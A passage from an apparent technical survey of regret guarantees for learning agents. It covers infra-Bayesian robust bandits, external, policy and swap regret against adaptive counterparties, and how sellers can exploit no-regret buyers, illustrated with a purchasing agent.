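Kosoy's thesis gives a learner for hypotheses with a linear structure. It builds on optimism under uncertainty, a standard approach to bandit problems in which the learner acts as if the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data were true. Kosoy's learner also assumes that the adversary does the worst that hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Pathak report regret of order √T, which no learner can improve on in general because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

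Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider range of problems. They adapt a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret a learner must risk while it can't yet tell apart hypotheses that favour different actions. Their upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but together they determine which lists of hypotheses allow regret to grow more slowly than T by some fixed power. For linear robust bandits, regret now grows with the dimension Z of the list instead of Z², so at Z = 20 a factor of 400 becomes 20. They also study episodes with S states, A actions and H steps, where an adversary chooses among the permitted transitions. Over T episodes, regret is of the order of

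$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

up to logarithms, while the earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, those powers of T are 1,000 and 10,000. Appel and Kosoy don't provide an efficient algorithm, so these bounds show how much data a learner needs but not that any computer could run it.

Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 preprint gives the first polynomial-time learner for infinitely many arms, with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Arms and outcomes are points in balls, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the average outcome to the arm, and the adversary chooses everything else. When buying goods, for example, a hypothesis might fix their average quality at each price but allow any pattern of delays by the seller.

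The equations must also satisfy a transversality condition, which requires the flat set of solutions to cut through the ball of outcomes at a clear angle, not graze its edge. Take a disc of radius 1 and a horizontal line at height 1, which touches the disc at a single point. If the learner places the line at 0.99 instead, the possible outcomes stretch 0.14 to either side, so an error of 0.01 in the hypothesis causes a much larger error in the worst case. The same error at height 0.5 moves the ends of the segment by only 0.006. The regret bound grows as the cut gets closer to grazing the edge.

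A simpler version of the learner maintains an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it considers possible. In each block of n rounds, it plays the arm with the best worst-case reward in the ellipsoid. If the block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. This happens only about log n times, with a loss of at most about n each time. In every other block, the average reward is at most about 1/√n below V*. With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, both kinds of loss come to about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The final version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are far enough from what the learner expected, which lowers the total loss to about 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs under their direction, so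 an independent check of the proofs would be valuable.

Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, meaning it has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. These generalizations include letting the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), letting the arms form a general polytope, or making the equations slightly more complex. In these cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

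A purchasing agent might naturally record every delivery as good, inferior or missing, in which case the possible probabilities of the three outcomes form a triangle, which is a simplex. The new learner therefore doesn't cover such an agent if it chooses from a continuous range of orders. If the agent only chooses among a fixed number of sellers, an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm is enough.

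### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems without changing states. In one test with two arms, the chance of a reward could change every round, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Bayesian agents that were certain of a wrong pair of probabilities could choose the first arm and average as little as 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

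A harder test had one arm that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that did so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first arm also had a small chance of giving −1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned an initial probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse of the two cases. The table shows results for agents that always chose the action they currently valued most.

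| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped when the prior was wrong. In that case, the catastrophe rate was 64.5% and the median regret was 595.2.

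In mostly safe worlds, caution led to high regret. The median was 39.6, which is consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the agent chose the worse arm 99 times, with a regret of 0.4 each time. The agent thus gained almost nothing from the world being safe. Aryal and colleagues also report that its regret remains linear, so these experiments don't demonstrate the learning that the theorems describe.

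### How much the guarantee is worth

Critics argue that the general guarantees are weak because they let an agent waste any good fortune that its hypotheses don't explain. Suppose the benchmark is 0.5 per order and a seller delivers 0.9. An agent that spends 0.4 per order on a useless service still averages 0.5 and has no regret. The critics' own example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough unexpected good things happen to it, the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

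One possible fix is to add hypotheses about good fortune, such as "at least 35 of every 100 deliveries are good". But if the runs of good and bad deliveries keep getting longer, as they did with the seller whose runs kept doubling, they eventually falsify every such hypothesis, even though many deliveries are good. A hypothesis about the average over the agent's whole lifetime doesn't work either, because the agent might have to spend much of its life testing it.

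The critics accept that partial hypotheses are an improvement. If the list includes the hypothesis that every second delivery arrives on time, with no limit on the others, low regret rules out the policy of paying a surcharge while deliveries alternate between on time and late. The adversary can make all the other deliveries late, so an agent with that policy would pay forever. The list doesn't need a full description of the warehouse to rule out this policy, but it is still unclear how detailed it must be to rule out such failures in general.

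Supporters reply that a regret bound is only a minimum requirement, and that the algorithms that satisfy it usually behave better than it requires. An optimistic learner follows the best policy for some hypothesis that fits the data, so it touches the stove only if that would be worthwhile under a plausible hypothesis. They add that a rich enough list of hypotheses may always contain one like this, in which case no learner could safely stop exploring. Kosoy has considered a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal after every history. This requirement can't work as first stated, because two hypotheses can be true at once without any policy being optimal for both.

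## Guarantees against a counterparty about which nothing is known

An agent can guarantee itself its maxmin value against any counterparty. This value is 1 per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and, for the purchasing agent, the reward for declining every offer. The agent can also guarantee sublinear external regret against any counterparty, which means it earns nearly as much per round as the best single action would have earned against the moves the counterparty actually made. This guarantee implies the maxmin guarantee and is often stronger, but it doesn't account for how the counterparty would have reacted to different actions.

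### From the maxmin value to external regret

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, an agent that picks each move with probability 1/3 averages 0, the maxmin value, against any opponent. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) considers an opponent who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second half. Always playing paper would have won half the games and drawn the rest, for an average of 0.5. An agent with sublinear external regret must therefore average close to 0.5 or more if there are enough games, whereas the agent that picks at random still averages 0.

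Low external regret also secures the maxmin value. Against any sequence of counterparty moves, the agent's maxmin strategy would have averaged at least the maxmin value. That average is a weighted mean of what the single actions would have earned, so at least one of them would have earned as much, and an agent with low external regret does nearly as well as the best single action. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) proves this for two-player zero-sum games.

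### Multiplicative weights

A learning agent can fail badly if it always chooses the action with the best record so far. Suppose seller A gives a payoff of 0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 0 and 1, while seller B gives 0 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and 0. In every round after the first, the seller with the better record gives 0. After 10,000 rounds the agent has at most 0.5 in total, although always choosing the same seller would have given it about 5,000.

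The multiplicative-weights algorithm avoids this by choosing at random and shifting the probabilities gradually. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012) surveys the algorithm's uses in many fields. Each of the n actions starts with a weight of 1, and every round has three steps.

1. The agent picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. It observes the reward r_i, between 0 and 1, that each action i would have earned in this round.
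3. It multiplies the weight of each action i by e^(ηr_i), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, W, which starts at n. After T rounds, the best action alone has a weight of e^(ηG_best), where G_best is the total it would have earned, so W is at least this large. In each round, W grows by a factor equal to the average of e^(ηr_i) under the agent's probabilities. A lemma by Hoeffding limits the logarithm of this factor to η times the agent's expected reward plus η²/8. Together these give

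$$\eta G_{\text{best}}-\ln n\;\le\;\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\le\;\eta G_{\text{agent}}+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

Dividing by η and choosing η = √(8 ln n / T) yields

$$G_{\text{best}}-G_{\text{agent}}\le\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln n}.$$

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. It grows slowly with the number of actions, reaching only about 186 with 1,000 actions.

The proof uses no information about where the rewards come from. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the bound still holds if the counterparty reacts to the agent's earlier moves. The agent's actual total reward also depends on luck. In the example, luck adds at most 122 to the regret with probability at least 95%, bringing the bound to about 230. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also show that no algorithm has a substantially better worst-case bound when there are many actions and many rounds.

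The guarantee still requires that the counterparty not see the agent's random choice before moving, and that the agent find out what every action would have earned. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent can work this out from its partner's move, but a purchasing agent learns only what its chosen seller ships. It can use Exp3, a version of the algorithm that estimates the missing rewards. Arora, Dekel and Tewari quote a bound of √(7Tn ln n) for Exp3 in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). In the example, this is about 1,270, or 0.13 per order.

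### What external regret leaves out

Over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that always cheats earns 104, while one that is always honest earns 300. Yet the agent that always cheats has zero external regret, because external regret holds the partner's moves fixed. The partner was honest once and cheated 99 times, and constant honesty against those moves would have earned only 3.

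Even the agent that cooperates has an external regret of 200. Its partner is honest in all 100 rounds, and constant cheating against those moves would have earned 500 instead of 300.

This happens with every algorithm that has sublinear external regret. Whatever the partner does, cheating yields a payoff at least 1 higher than honesty, so each honest round adds at least 1 to the regret against constant cheating. The share of honest rounds must therefore shrink to zero. The tit-for-tat partner then cheats in nearly every round too, and the agent's average payoff falls to 1.

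Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that an agent can lower its external regret by making its alternatives worse. If a marketplace bans the purchasing agent in the first week, the agent would earn nothing from any seller there from then on. Its external regret therefore stops growing, although it has learned nothing about choosing sellers.

### Policy regret

To correct this, Arora, Dekel and Tewari define policy regret, which compares the agent's total with what it would have earned if it had played differently from the start. Let r_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the reward in round t after the agent has played the actions a₁ to a_t. The counterparty's reactions are part of this function. The two kinds of regret are then

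$$R_{\text{external}}=\max_a\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big],$$

$$R_{\text{policy}}=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a,\dots,a)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

External regret replaces only the agent's latest action, while policy regret replaces its whole history of actions. If the counterparty ignores the agent's past actions, the two are equal. The table shows how much they can differ over 100 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner.

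| Agent's play | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always honest | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Low policy regret doesn't imply low external regret, so policy regret isn't simply a stricter standard. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that with some counterparties, every sequence of actions that makes one kind of regret sublinear makes the other linear. Anyone stating a guarantee must therefore choose between the two.

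The conflict can disappear if the counterparty is also a learner that changes its behaviour slowly. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that when both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, such as multiplicative weights, both also have low policy regret with respect to changes in their last m moves. They can still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up cheating almost every time and average about 1 each. Neither has much policy regret, because a partner of this kind would also have cheated an agent that was always honest.

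### Why long memories rule out low policy regret

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every counterparty. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with a counterparty whose rewards depend only on the agent's first action. Let y be an action that the agent picks in the first round with probability p > 0. If the agent picks y, it receives a reward of 0 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it receives 1 in every later round. Playing any one other action throughout would have earned T − 1 over those rounds, while the agent's expected reward is only (1 − p)(T − 1), so its policy regret is at least p(T − 1). With ten actions, at least one has a first-round probability of 10% or more, and if y is that action, the agent loses an average of at least 0.1 per later round.

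The counterparty's memory acts as a trap here, like the exclusive contract that the agent can never end. External regret does not reveal the trap, because after the first round every action has the same payoff and the agent's external regret is zero.

A counterparty can also defeat a learner by simulating it. In another example from Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the counterparty runs a copy of Exp3 and assigns each action a larger loss the more likely Exp3 is to choose it. Exp3 ends up choosing uniformly at random, and with ten actions it loses about 0.1 per round. Playing any single action throughout would have lost almost nothing per round in the long run.

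### Counterparties with a limited memory

Low policy regret becomes possible if the counterparty's reaction depends only on the agent's previous m moves. For tit-for-tat, m is 1. The agent can achieve it by repeating each action long enough to see how the counterparty responds.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari divide the rounds into blocks of length τ. At the start of each block, an ordinary learning algorithm picks an action, and the agent plays it throughout the block. The algorithm then receives the block's average reward as if it were the reward for a single round. With blocks of ten rounds and a tit-for-tat partner, the agent earns the following totals.

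| | Honest in the previous block | Cheated in the previous block |
|---|---|---|
| Honest in this block | 30 | 27 |
| Cheats in this block | 14 | 10 |

In single rounds cheating always looks better, but in blocks honesty does, so the same algorithm now learns to be honest.

Only the first m rounds of a block depend on what the agent did in earlier blocks, and this costs at most m per block. If the ordinary algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

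$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, a block length proportional to T^(1/3) gives a bound of

$$(m+1)(7n\ln n)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus smaller terms. The agent doesn't need to know m. With ten actions and m equal to 1, the bound is about 5,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.5 per round, and falls to about 0.11 per round after a million. If m is 10, it takes more than 200 million rounds to reach 0.1.

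Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, find that the lowest attainable regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) when switching actions has a cost and the agent sees only its own rewards. A seller can create such a cost by charging a setup fee whenever the agent returns from a competitor, which requires remembering only the agent's previous move. At this rate, halving the average regret takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times at the usual √T rate.

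The theorem's definition of memory counts only the agent's moves, so it excludes some partners that look only at the last round. A grim-trigger partner, which never forgives the agent's first cheating, can work this way. If it is honest exactly when both players were honest in the last round, then after the agent cheats once, the partner's own cheating in each round makes it cheat again in the next. A claim that a counterparty "remembers one round" is therefore not enough to apply the bound. For an unknown seller with a database, any limit on memory is a substantial assumption.

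### Games with states

A negotiation usually has several steps, and what the players can gain at each step depends on their earlier actions. A Markov game models this with states, where the next state depends on the current one and on both players' actions. Liu and colleagues study K episodes of H steps each and compare the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. This benchmark assumes that the counterparty would have used the same policy in each episode as it actually did. It therefore accounts for how the counterparty reacts within an episode, but not for how it reacts from one episode to the next.

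Their simplest lower bound needs only one state and two actions per player. Before each episode, the counterparty tosses a fair coin to choose each of its H moves. The agent earns 1 if its last action matches the counterparty's last move, and nothing otherwise. Since the last move is a coin toss, every algorithm averages 0.5 per episode.

In hindsight, however, a policy that uses the history can do much better. With 20 steps, the first 19 moves can form 524,288 different sequences. In 1,000 episodes, these opening sequences are almost all different, so some policy maps nearly every one to the last move that followed it. That policy would have earned almost 1,000, while the agent's expected total is 500. In general, regret grows linearly until the number of episodes is on the order of 2^H, even if the counterparty reveals its policy after every episode.

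This is mainly a problem with the benchmark. The winning policy encodes the results of the coin tosses, so nobody could have identified it beforehand. An agent could have linear regret in this game without making any avoidable mistakes.

A smaller benchmark avoids this problem. Suppose the agent competes only with Markov policies, which choose an action from the current state and step alone, and the counterparty reveals its policy after each episode. Liu and colleagues then give an algorithm with regret of the order of

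$$\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$$

up to logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the number of pairs of actions. With 10 steps, 5 states and 4 pairs, and ignoring constants, this is 1,000√K. It falls to 1 per episode, out of a possible 10, after a million episodes. They also obtain sublinear regret against all policies if the counterparty uses only a small number of different ones.

If the agent sees only the counterparty's actions, regret can again be exponential in H, even against Markov policies and in a game of constant size. The counterparty's memory then works like a hidden part of the environment. One example is the seller whose discount depends on a single sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices. An unknown seller has little reason to reveal its policy, so an agent in an open market usually sees only the seller's actions.

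Computation is also an obstacle. Liu and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret that grows polynomially with the size of the game and as K raised to a fixed power below 1. This holds even when the agent knows the game, sees the counterparty's policy after each episode, and knows the short list of policies it comes from.

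### Counterparties that react to the agent's policy

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to Markov games. In its model, the counterparty chooses its policy for each episode after seeing the agent's policies for that episode and all earlier ones. The paper identifies three barriers.

- If the counterparty can remember all of the agent's earlier policies, policy regret can be linear. As in the repeated game, it can base everything on the first episode.
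- If the counterparty changes its response over time, the agent may need exponentially many episodes even when the counterparty ignores it. With L different counterparty policies, the lower bound is of the order of √(T(SA/L)^L), where T is the number of episodes and A is now the number of the agent's actions. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 policies, and ignoring constants, regret stays above 0.1 per episode for about 100 million episodes.
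- If the counterparty always responds in the same way, and only to the current policy, regret can still grow linearly until the agent has tried every policy it has. The counterparty may cooperate with exactly one of them and give no hint which one.

The number of policies can be huge. With five steps, four states and two actions, the agent has 2²⁰ deterministic Markov policies, or about a million.

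For their positive results, Nguyen-Tang and Arora add the assumption that the counterparty is consistent. If two of the agent's policies agree in a certain state at a certain step, the counterparty must respond to both in the same way there. The agent can then learn the responses one state at a time instead of one policy at a time. If the counterparty has B actions and responds only to the current policy, policy regret is at most of the order of

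$$H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2BT}$$

up to logarithms. In the example with a million policies and two actions for the counterparty, this comes to about 0.32 per episode after a million episodes, out of a possible 5. A second algorithm handles longer memories, but it needs an upper limit on the memory. Its bound also gets worse if the agent can reach some situations only rarely. Both algorithms search through the whole set of policies, so they would be slow in practice.

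Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested counterparty would be consistent. This is doubtful if the counterparty plans ahead. A seller has a reason to ship good products now if it expects a large order later, but not if it expects no further orders. The agent may treat small orders identically in both cases, but the seller's best response to a small order differs. Assuming consistency therefore excludes a seller who builds up trust in order to exploit it, which is one of the main dangers in an open environment.

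### Choosing a target class

Since no algorithm does well against every counterparty, a designer can choose a class of counterparties to do well against and require less against the rest. Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed a three-part criterion of this kind in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004) and developed it in *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (2005).

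1. Against any member of the target class, the agent earns nearly as much as a best response would.
2. Against copies of itself, it reaches a good outcome for both players.
3. Against anyone else, it earns nearly the maxmin value.

The first part, targeted optimality, is more ambitious than low policy regret against constant actions, because its benchmark is the best strategy of any kind. The second part needs a definition of a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium of a single round gives each player a payoff of 1, so a designer who wants copies of the agent to get 3 each has to define a good outcome using an equilibrium of the repeated game.

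The agent gives up little to satisfy the third part. It can experiment freely until its total falls 1,000 points below what one point per round would have given it, then cheat in every remaining round. Cheating always earns at least 1 point per round, so the shortfall never grows beyond 1,000. Over 100,000 rounds, the agent averages at least 0.99 points per round against any partner.

What the agent is guaranteed depends mostly on the target class. Powers and Shoham first targeted stationary opponents, whose action probabilities never change, and then opponents with bounded memory. The table shows the long-run average payoff per round that the first and third parts guarantee, to within a small margin, when the opponent remembers only the agent's moves.

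| Target class | Always-honest partner | Tit-for-tat partner | Grim-trigger partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partners with a fixed chance of honesty | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Partners who react only to the agent's last move | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A larger class gives a stronger guarantee but takes longer to learn. If the agent has two actions and a partner's reaction may depend on the agent's last m moves, there are 2^m possible recent histories, and the partner may react differently to each. There are about 1,000 histories for ten moves and more than a million for twenty. The policy-regret bound grows only in proportion to m + 1 because its benchmark includes only strategies that repeat a single action.

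For some classes of partners, no agent can guarantee near-best play against every member, however long it learns. For example, a designer can include in the target class either an always-honest partner or a grim-trigger partner, which is honest until the agent cheats once and then cheats forever, but not both. Near-best play against the always-honest partner requires cheating, but the agent can't rule out grim trigger without cheating, and cheating even once reduces its long-run average payoff against a grim-trigger partner from 3 to at most 1.

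## Guarantees against a counterparty that exploits learners

A seller who knows how the purchasing agent learns can plan its offers around the learning rule. Bounds on external regret still hold against such a seller. But *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proves that a seller can collect almost the full value of its goods from a buyer who uses a standard learning algorithm, even though the buyer's external regret per round goes to zero. Low swap regret, a stricter condition, prevents this in many games. An agent that knows something about its counterparty can sometimes earn more by accepting a little swap regret.

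### What a counterparty can earn by committing

Researchers call the player who plans ahead the optimizer and the other player the learner. The usual benchmark is the optimizer's Stackelberg value, the most it could average if it announced a fixed mix of actions and the learner then chose a best response. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, an optimizer can earn nearly this much against any learner with sublinear external regret. It only has to play close to that fixed mix in every round until the learner settles on the best response. So the learning rule itself is exploitable only if the optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value.

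In the prisoner's dilemma, the optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value of 1, because a learner with low external regret defects in nearly every round. Deng and colleagues show more generally that no optimizer can beat its Stackelberg value when the learner has only two actions, or when the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. A purchasing agent usually has more than two options, and a good purchase benefits both sides, so neither result protects it.

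### Free goods first, high prices later

Suppose a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The buyer's value for the item is 0.25 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the seller can't see this value. A seller who charges a constant price earns at most 0.25 per round on average, or 300 in total.

The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, which rarely chooses an action whose record is far behind the best one. If σ_i(t) is the total that action i would have earned in the first t of T rounds, the condition is

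$$\sigma_i(t)<\sigma_j(t)-\gamma T\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr[\text{action } i \text{ in round } t]\le\gamma$$

for some γ that goes to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights and common versions of Exp3 satisfy it. In the earlier example of multiplicative weights, with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, an action whose record trails the best by 150 has less than a 0.2% chance of being chosen.

In the example from Braverman and colleagues, the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 in the remaining 600. The buyer learns separately for each of its three values, so it has three records of what buying would have earned.

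| Buyer's value | Record after round 600 | Change per round at a price of 1 | When buying stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 150 | −0.75 | After round 800 |
| 0.5 | 300 | −0.5 | After round 1,200 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Never |

The buyer pays 1 in every round from 601 to 800, which brings the seller 200. In the last 400 rounds, the buyer buys only when its value is 0.5 or 1, which is half the time, so the seller earns another 200. The total of 400 is a third more than any constant price would bring.

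The buyer has no external regret at any of its values. At 0.25 and 0.5 its gains and losses cancel out, so it ends with zero, as it would have by never buying. The exception for learners with two actions doesn't apply, even though the buyer only buys or declines, because it must plan for three possible values and so has eight plans to choose from.

If the buyer has more bids to choose from, the seller can stagger periods of free and overpriced goods so that the buyer purchases in every round but finishes with almost no net gain. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller's revenue then approaches the item's full average value, here 0.5 per round or 600 in total. The seller can fix the schedule in advance without knowing how likely each value is or which mean-based algorithm the buyer uses, so keeping the algorithm's details secret doesn't protect the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret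 Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several buyers.

Braverman and colleagues argue that the overpayment is obvious only to someone who knows the price schedule. The buyer doesn't, so it can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a brief anomaly in a relationship that has so far been excellent.

One defence is never to bid more than the item is worth. The seller can still gain from changing its terms over time, but much less. Braverman and colleagues give a linear program for the most it can earn, which is 350 for the three values above. A better defence is for the buyer to compare its results at each value with what it would have earned by acting as it does at lower values. At a value of 0.5, if it had copied its behaviour at 0.25, it would have stopped after round 800 with a total of 200 instead of zero. Against a buyer with low regret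 of this kind, no schedule earns the seller more in the long run than the best constant price.

### An example with three actions

Deng and colleagues show that exploitation doesn't require private values. In their example, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
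|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, which gives the optimizer −2. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, its expected payoff is 0 or less whichever column the learner plays.

It can do much better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The next table shows 1,000 rounds against a learner that always picks the action with the best record.

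| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Final records of Left, Middle and Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

The optimizer averages 0.9 per round, and this rises towards 1 as the small number in the first cell shrinks. Real mean-based algorithms switch more gradually, but the difference becomes negligible in a long game. The learner totals 0, as it would have by always playing Middle or Right, so its external regret is zero. Middle was the better choice throughout the last 450 rounds, but its payoffs in the first half were so low that the learner never played it.

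### Swap regret

Swap regret compares the learner's total with what it would have earned under the best rule π that replaces each action, wherever the learner played it, by another:

$$R_{\text{swap}}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(\pi(a_t))-r_t(a_t)\big]$$

Here a_t is the learner's action in round t, and r_t(a) is the reward that action a would have earned in that round. In the example, the learner would have earned 450 more by replacing Right with Middle and keeping Left unchanged, so its swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round.

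An agent can keep its swap regret low by judging each action only on the rounds in which it played that action. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why this defeats the optimizer here. When the learner switches from Left to Right, it starts a new record for Right. Middle gains 1 in each round of that record and Right gains nothing, so the learner soon moves to Middle, and the optimizer gets −2 per round.

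Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build an agent with low swap regret by running one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. In every round, each copy recommends probabilities for all the actions. The agent chooses its own probabilities so that picking a copy with those probabilities and then following its recommendation gives the same probabilities over actions. Each copy then learns from the round's rewards, scaled by the probability of its own action. The agent's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the multiplicative-weights bound on each copy's external regret is 107, so the agent's swap regret is at most about 1,070, or 0.11 per round.

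Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run from a learner with sublinear swap regret. Across the rounds in which the learner played a given action, the optimizer played some mix of its own actions. If swap regret is low and the learner played the action often, that action was close to a best response to the mix, since otherwise replacing it would have gained the learner a lot. The optimizer could therefore have announced the same mix and expected roughly the same response. By the definition of the Stackelberg value, its average in these rounds can't be much higher than that value. The same is true for every action the learner played often, and so for the game as a whole.

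Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn any sequence of rewards on which an algorithm has swap regret R into a game where an optimizer playing against the algorithm earns at least R/2 more than its total Stackelberg value.

The protection can take a very long time to become effective. Hartline states the bound as

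$$\text{optimizer's average}\le V+C\,r,$$

where V is the Stackelberg value, r is the learner's average swap regret and C is a constant that depends on the game. In his example the optimizer gains 1 each time the learner makes a mistake that costs the learner only a small amount ε, and C is 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, an average swap regret of 0.005 is consistent with the optimizer earning 0.5 per round above its Stackelberg value.

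Hartline also notes that games with private information or several moves in sequence need stronger conditions than low swap regret, and cites work from 2025 on those conditions. A purchasing agent has private information when its needs vary from order to order, and it makes several moves in sequence when it negotiates.

### When a little swap regret pays

These theorems limit the optimizer's payoff, which isn't the same as maximising the learner's. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) gives a game in which the two aims conflict. The learner now chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

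| | Optimizer plays R | Optimizer plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Learner plays B | 7.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 |
| Learner plays C | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

B always earns the learner more than C, so a learner with low swap regret almost never plays C. The optimizer then gets nothing from playing R, so it plays S. The learner responds with A and averages 3.

Suppose the learner instead offers to alternate between C against R and A against S. The learner then averages 5 and the optimizer 2, so the optimizer accepts. The learner has no external regret, because always playing B against the same moves would have averaged only 4.6. It does have some swap regret, because replacing C with B would have gained 0.05 per round. Giving up that 0.05 raises its average by 2. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) also finds that insisting on low swap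 regret can lower an agent's reward.

### Menus

Learning algorithms are hard to compare directly because an algorithm can respond differently to every history. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) reduces each algorithm to a simpler object called its menu. The menu is the set of long-run distributions over action pairs that an optimizer can bring about by playing against the algorithm. Each distribution determines both players' average payoffs, so choosing a strategy against the algorithm amounts to choosing an item from its menu.

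In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the menu of an agent that always cheats contains only outcomes in which that agent cheats and its partner plays any mix of honesty and cheating. The menu of grim trigger also includes permanent mutual honesty. A partner who wants the highest payoff picks that outcome, and both average 3.

An agent can't offer only mutual honesty, because its partner might cheat. A closed convex set of frequencies is a possible menu exactly when, for every mix of actions the optimizer might play, the learner has some mix that puts the resulting frequencies in the set. Adding items to a possible menu therefore gives another possible menu.

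All algorithms with sublinear swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every algorithm with sublinear external regret contains it. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every optimizer and clearly better against some. All algorithms with sublinear swap regret are Pareto-optimal, but in some games multiplicative weights is not.

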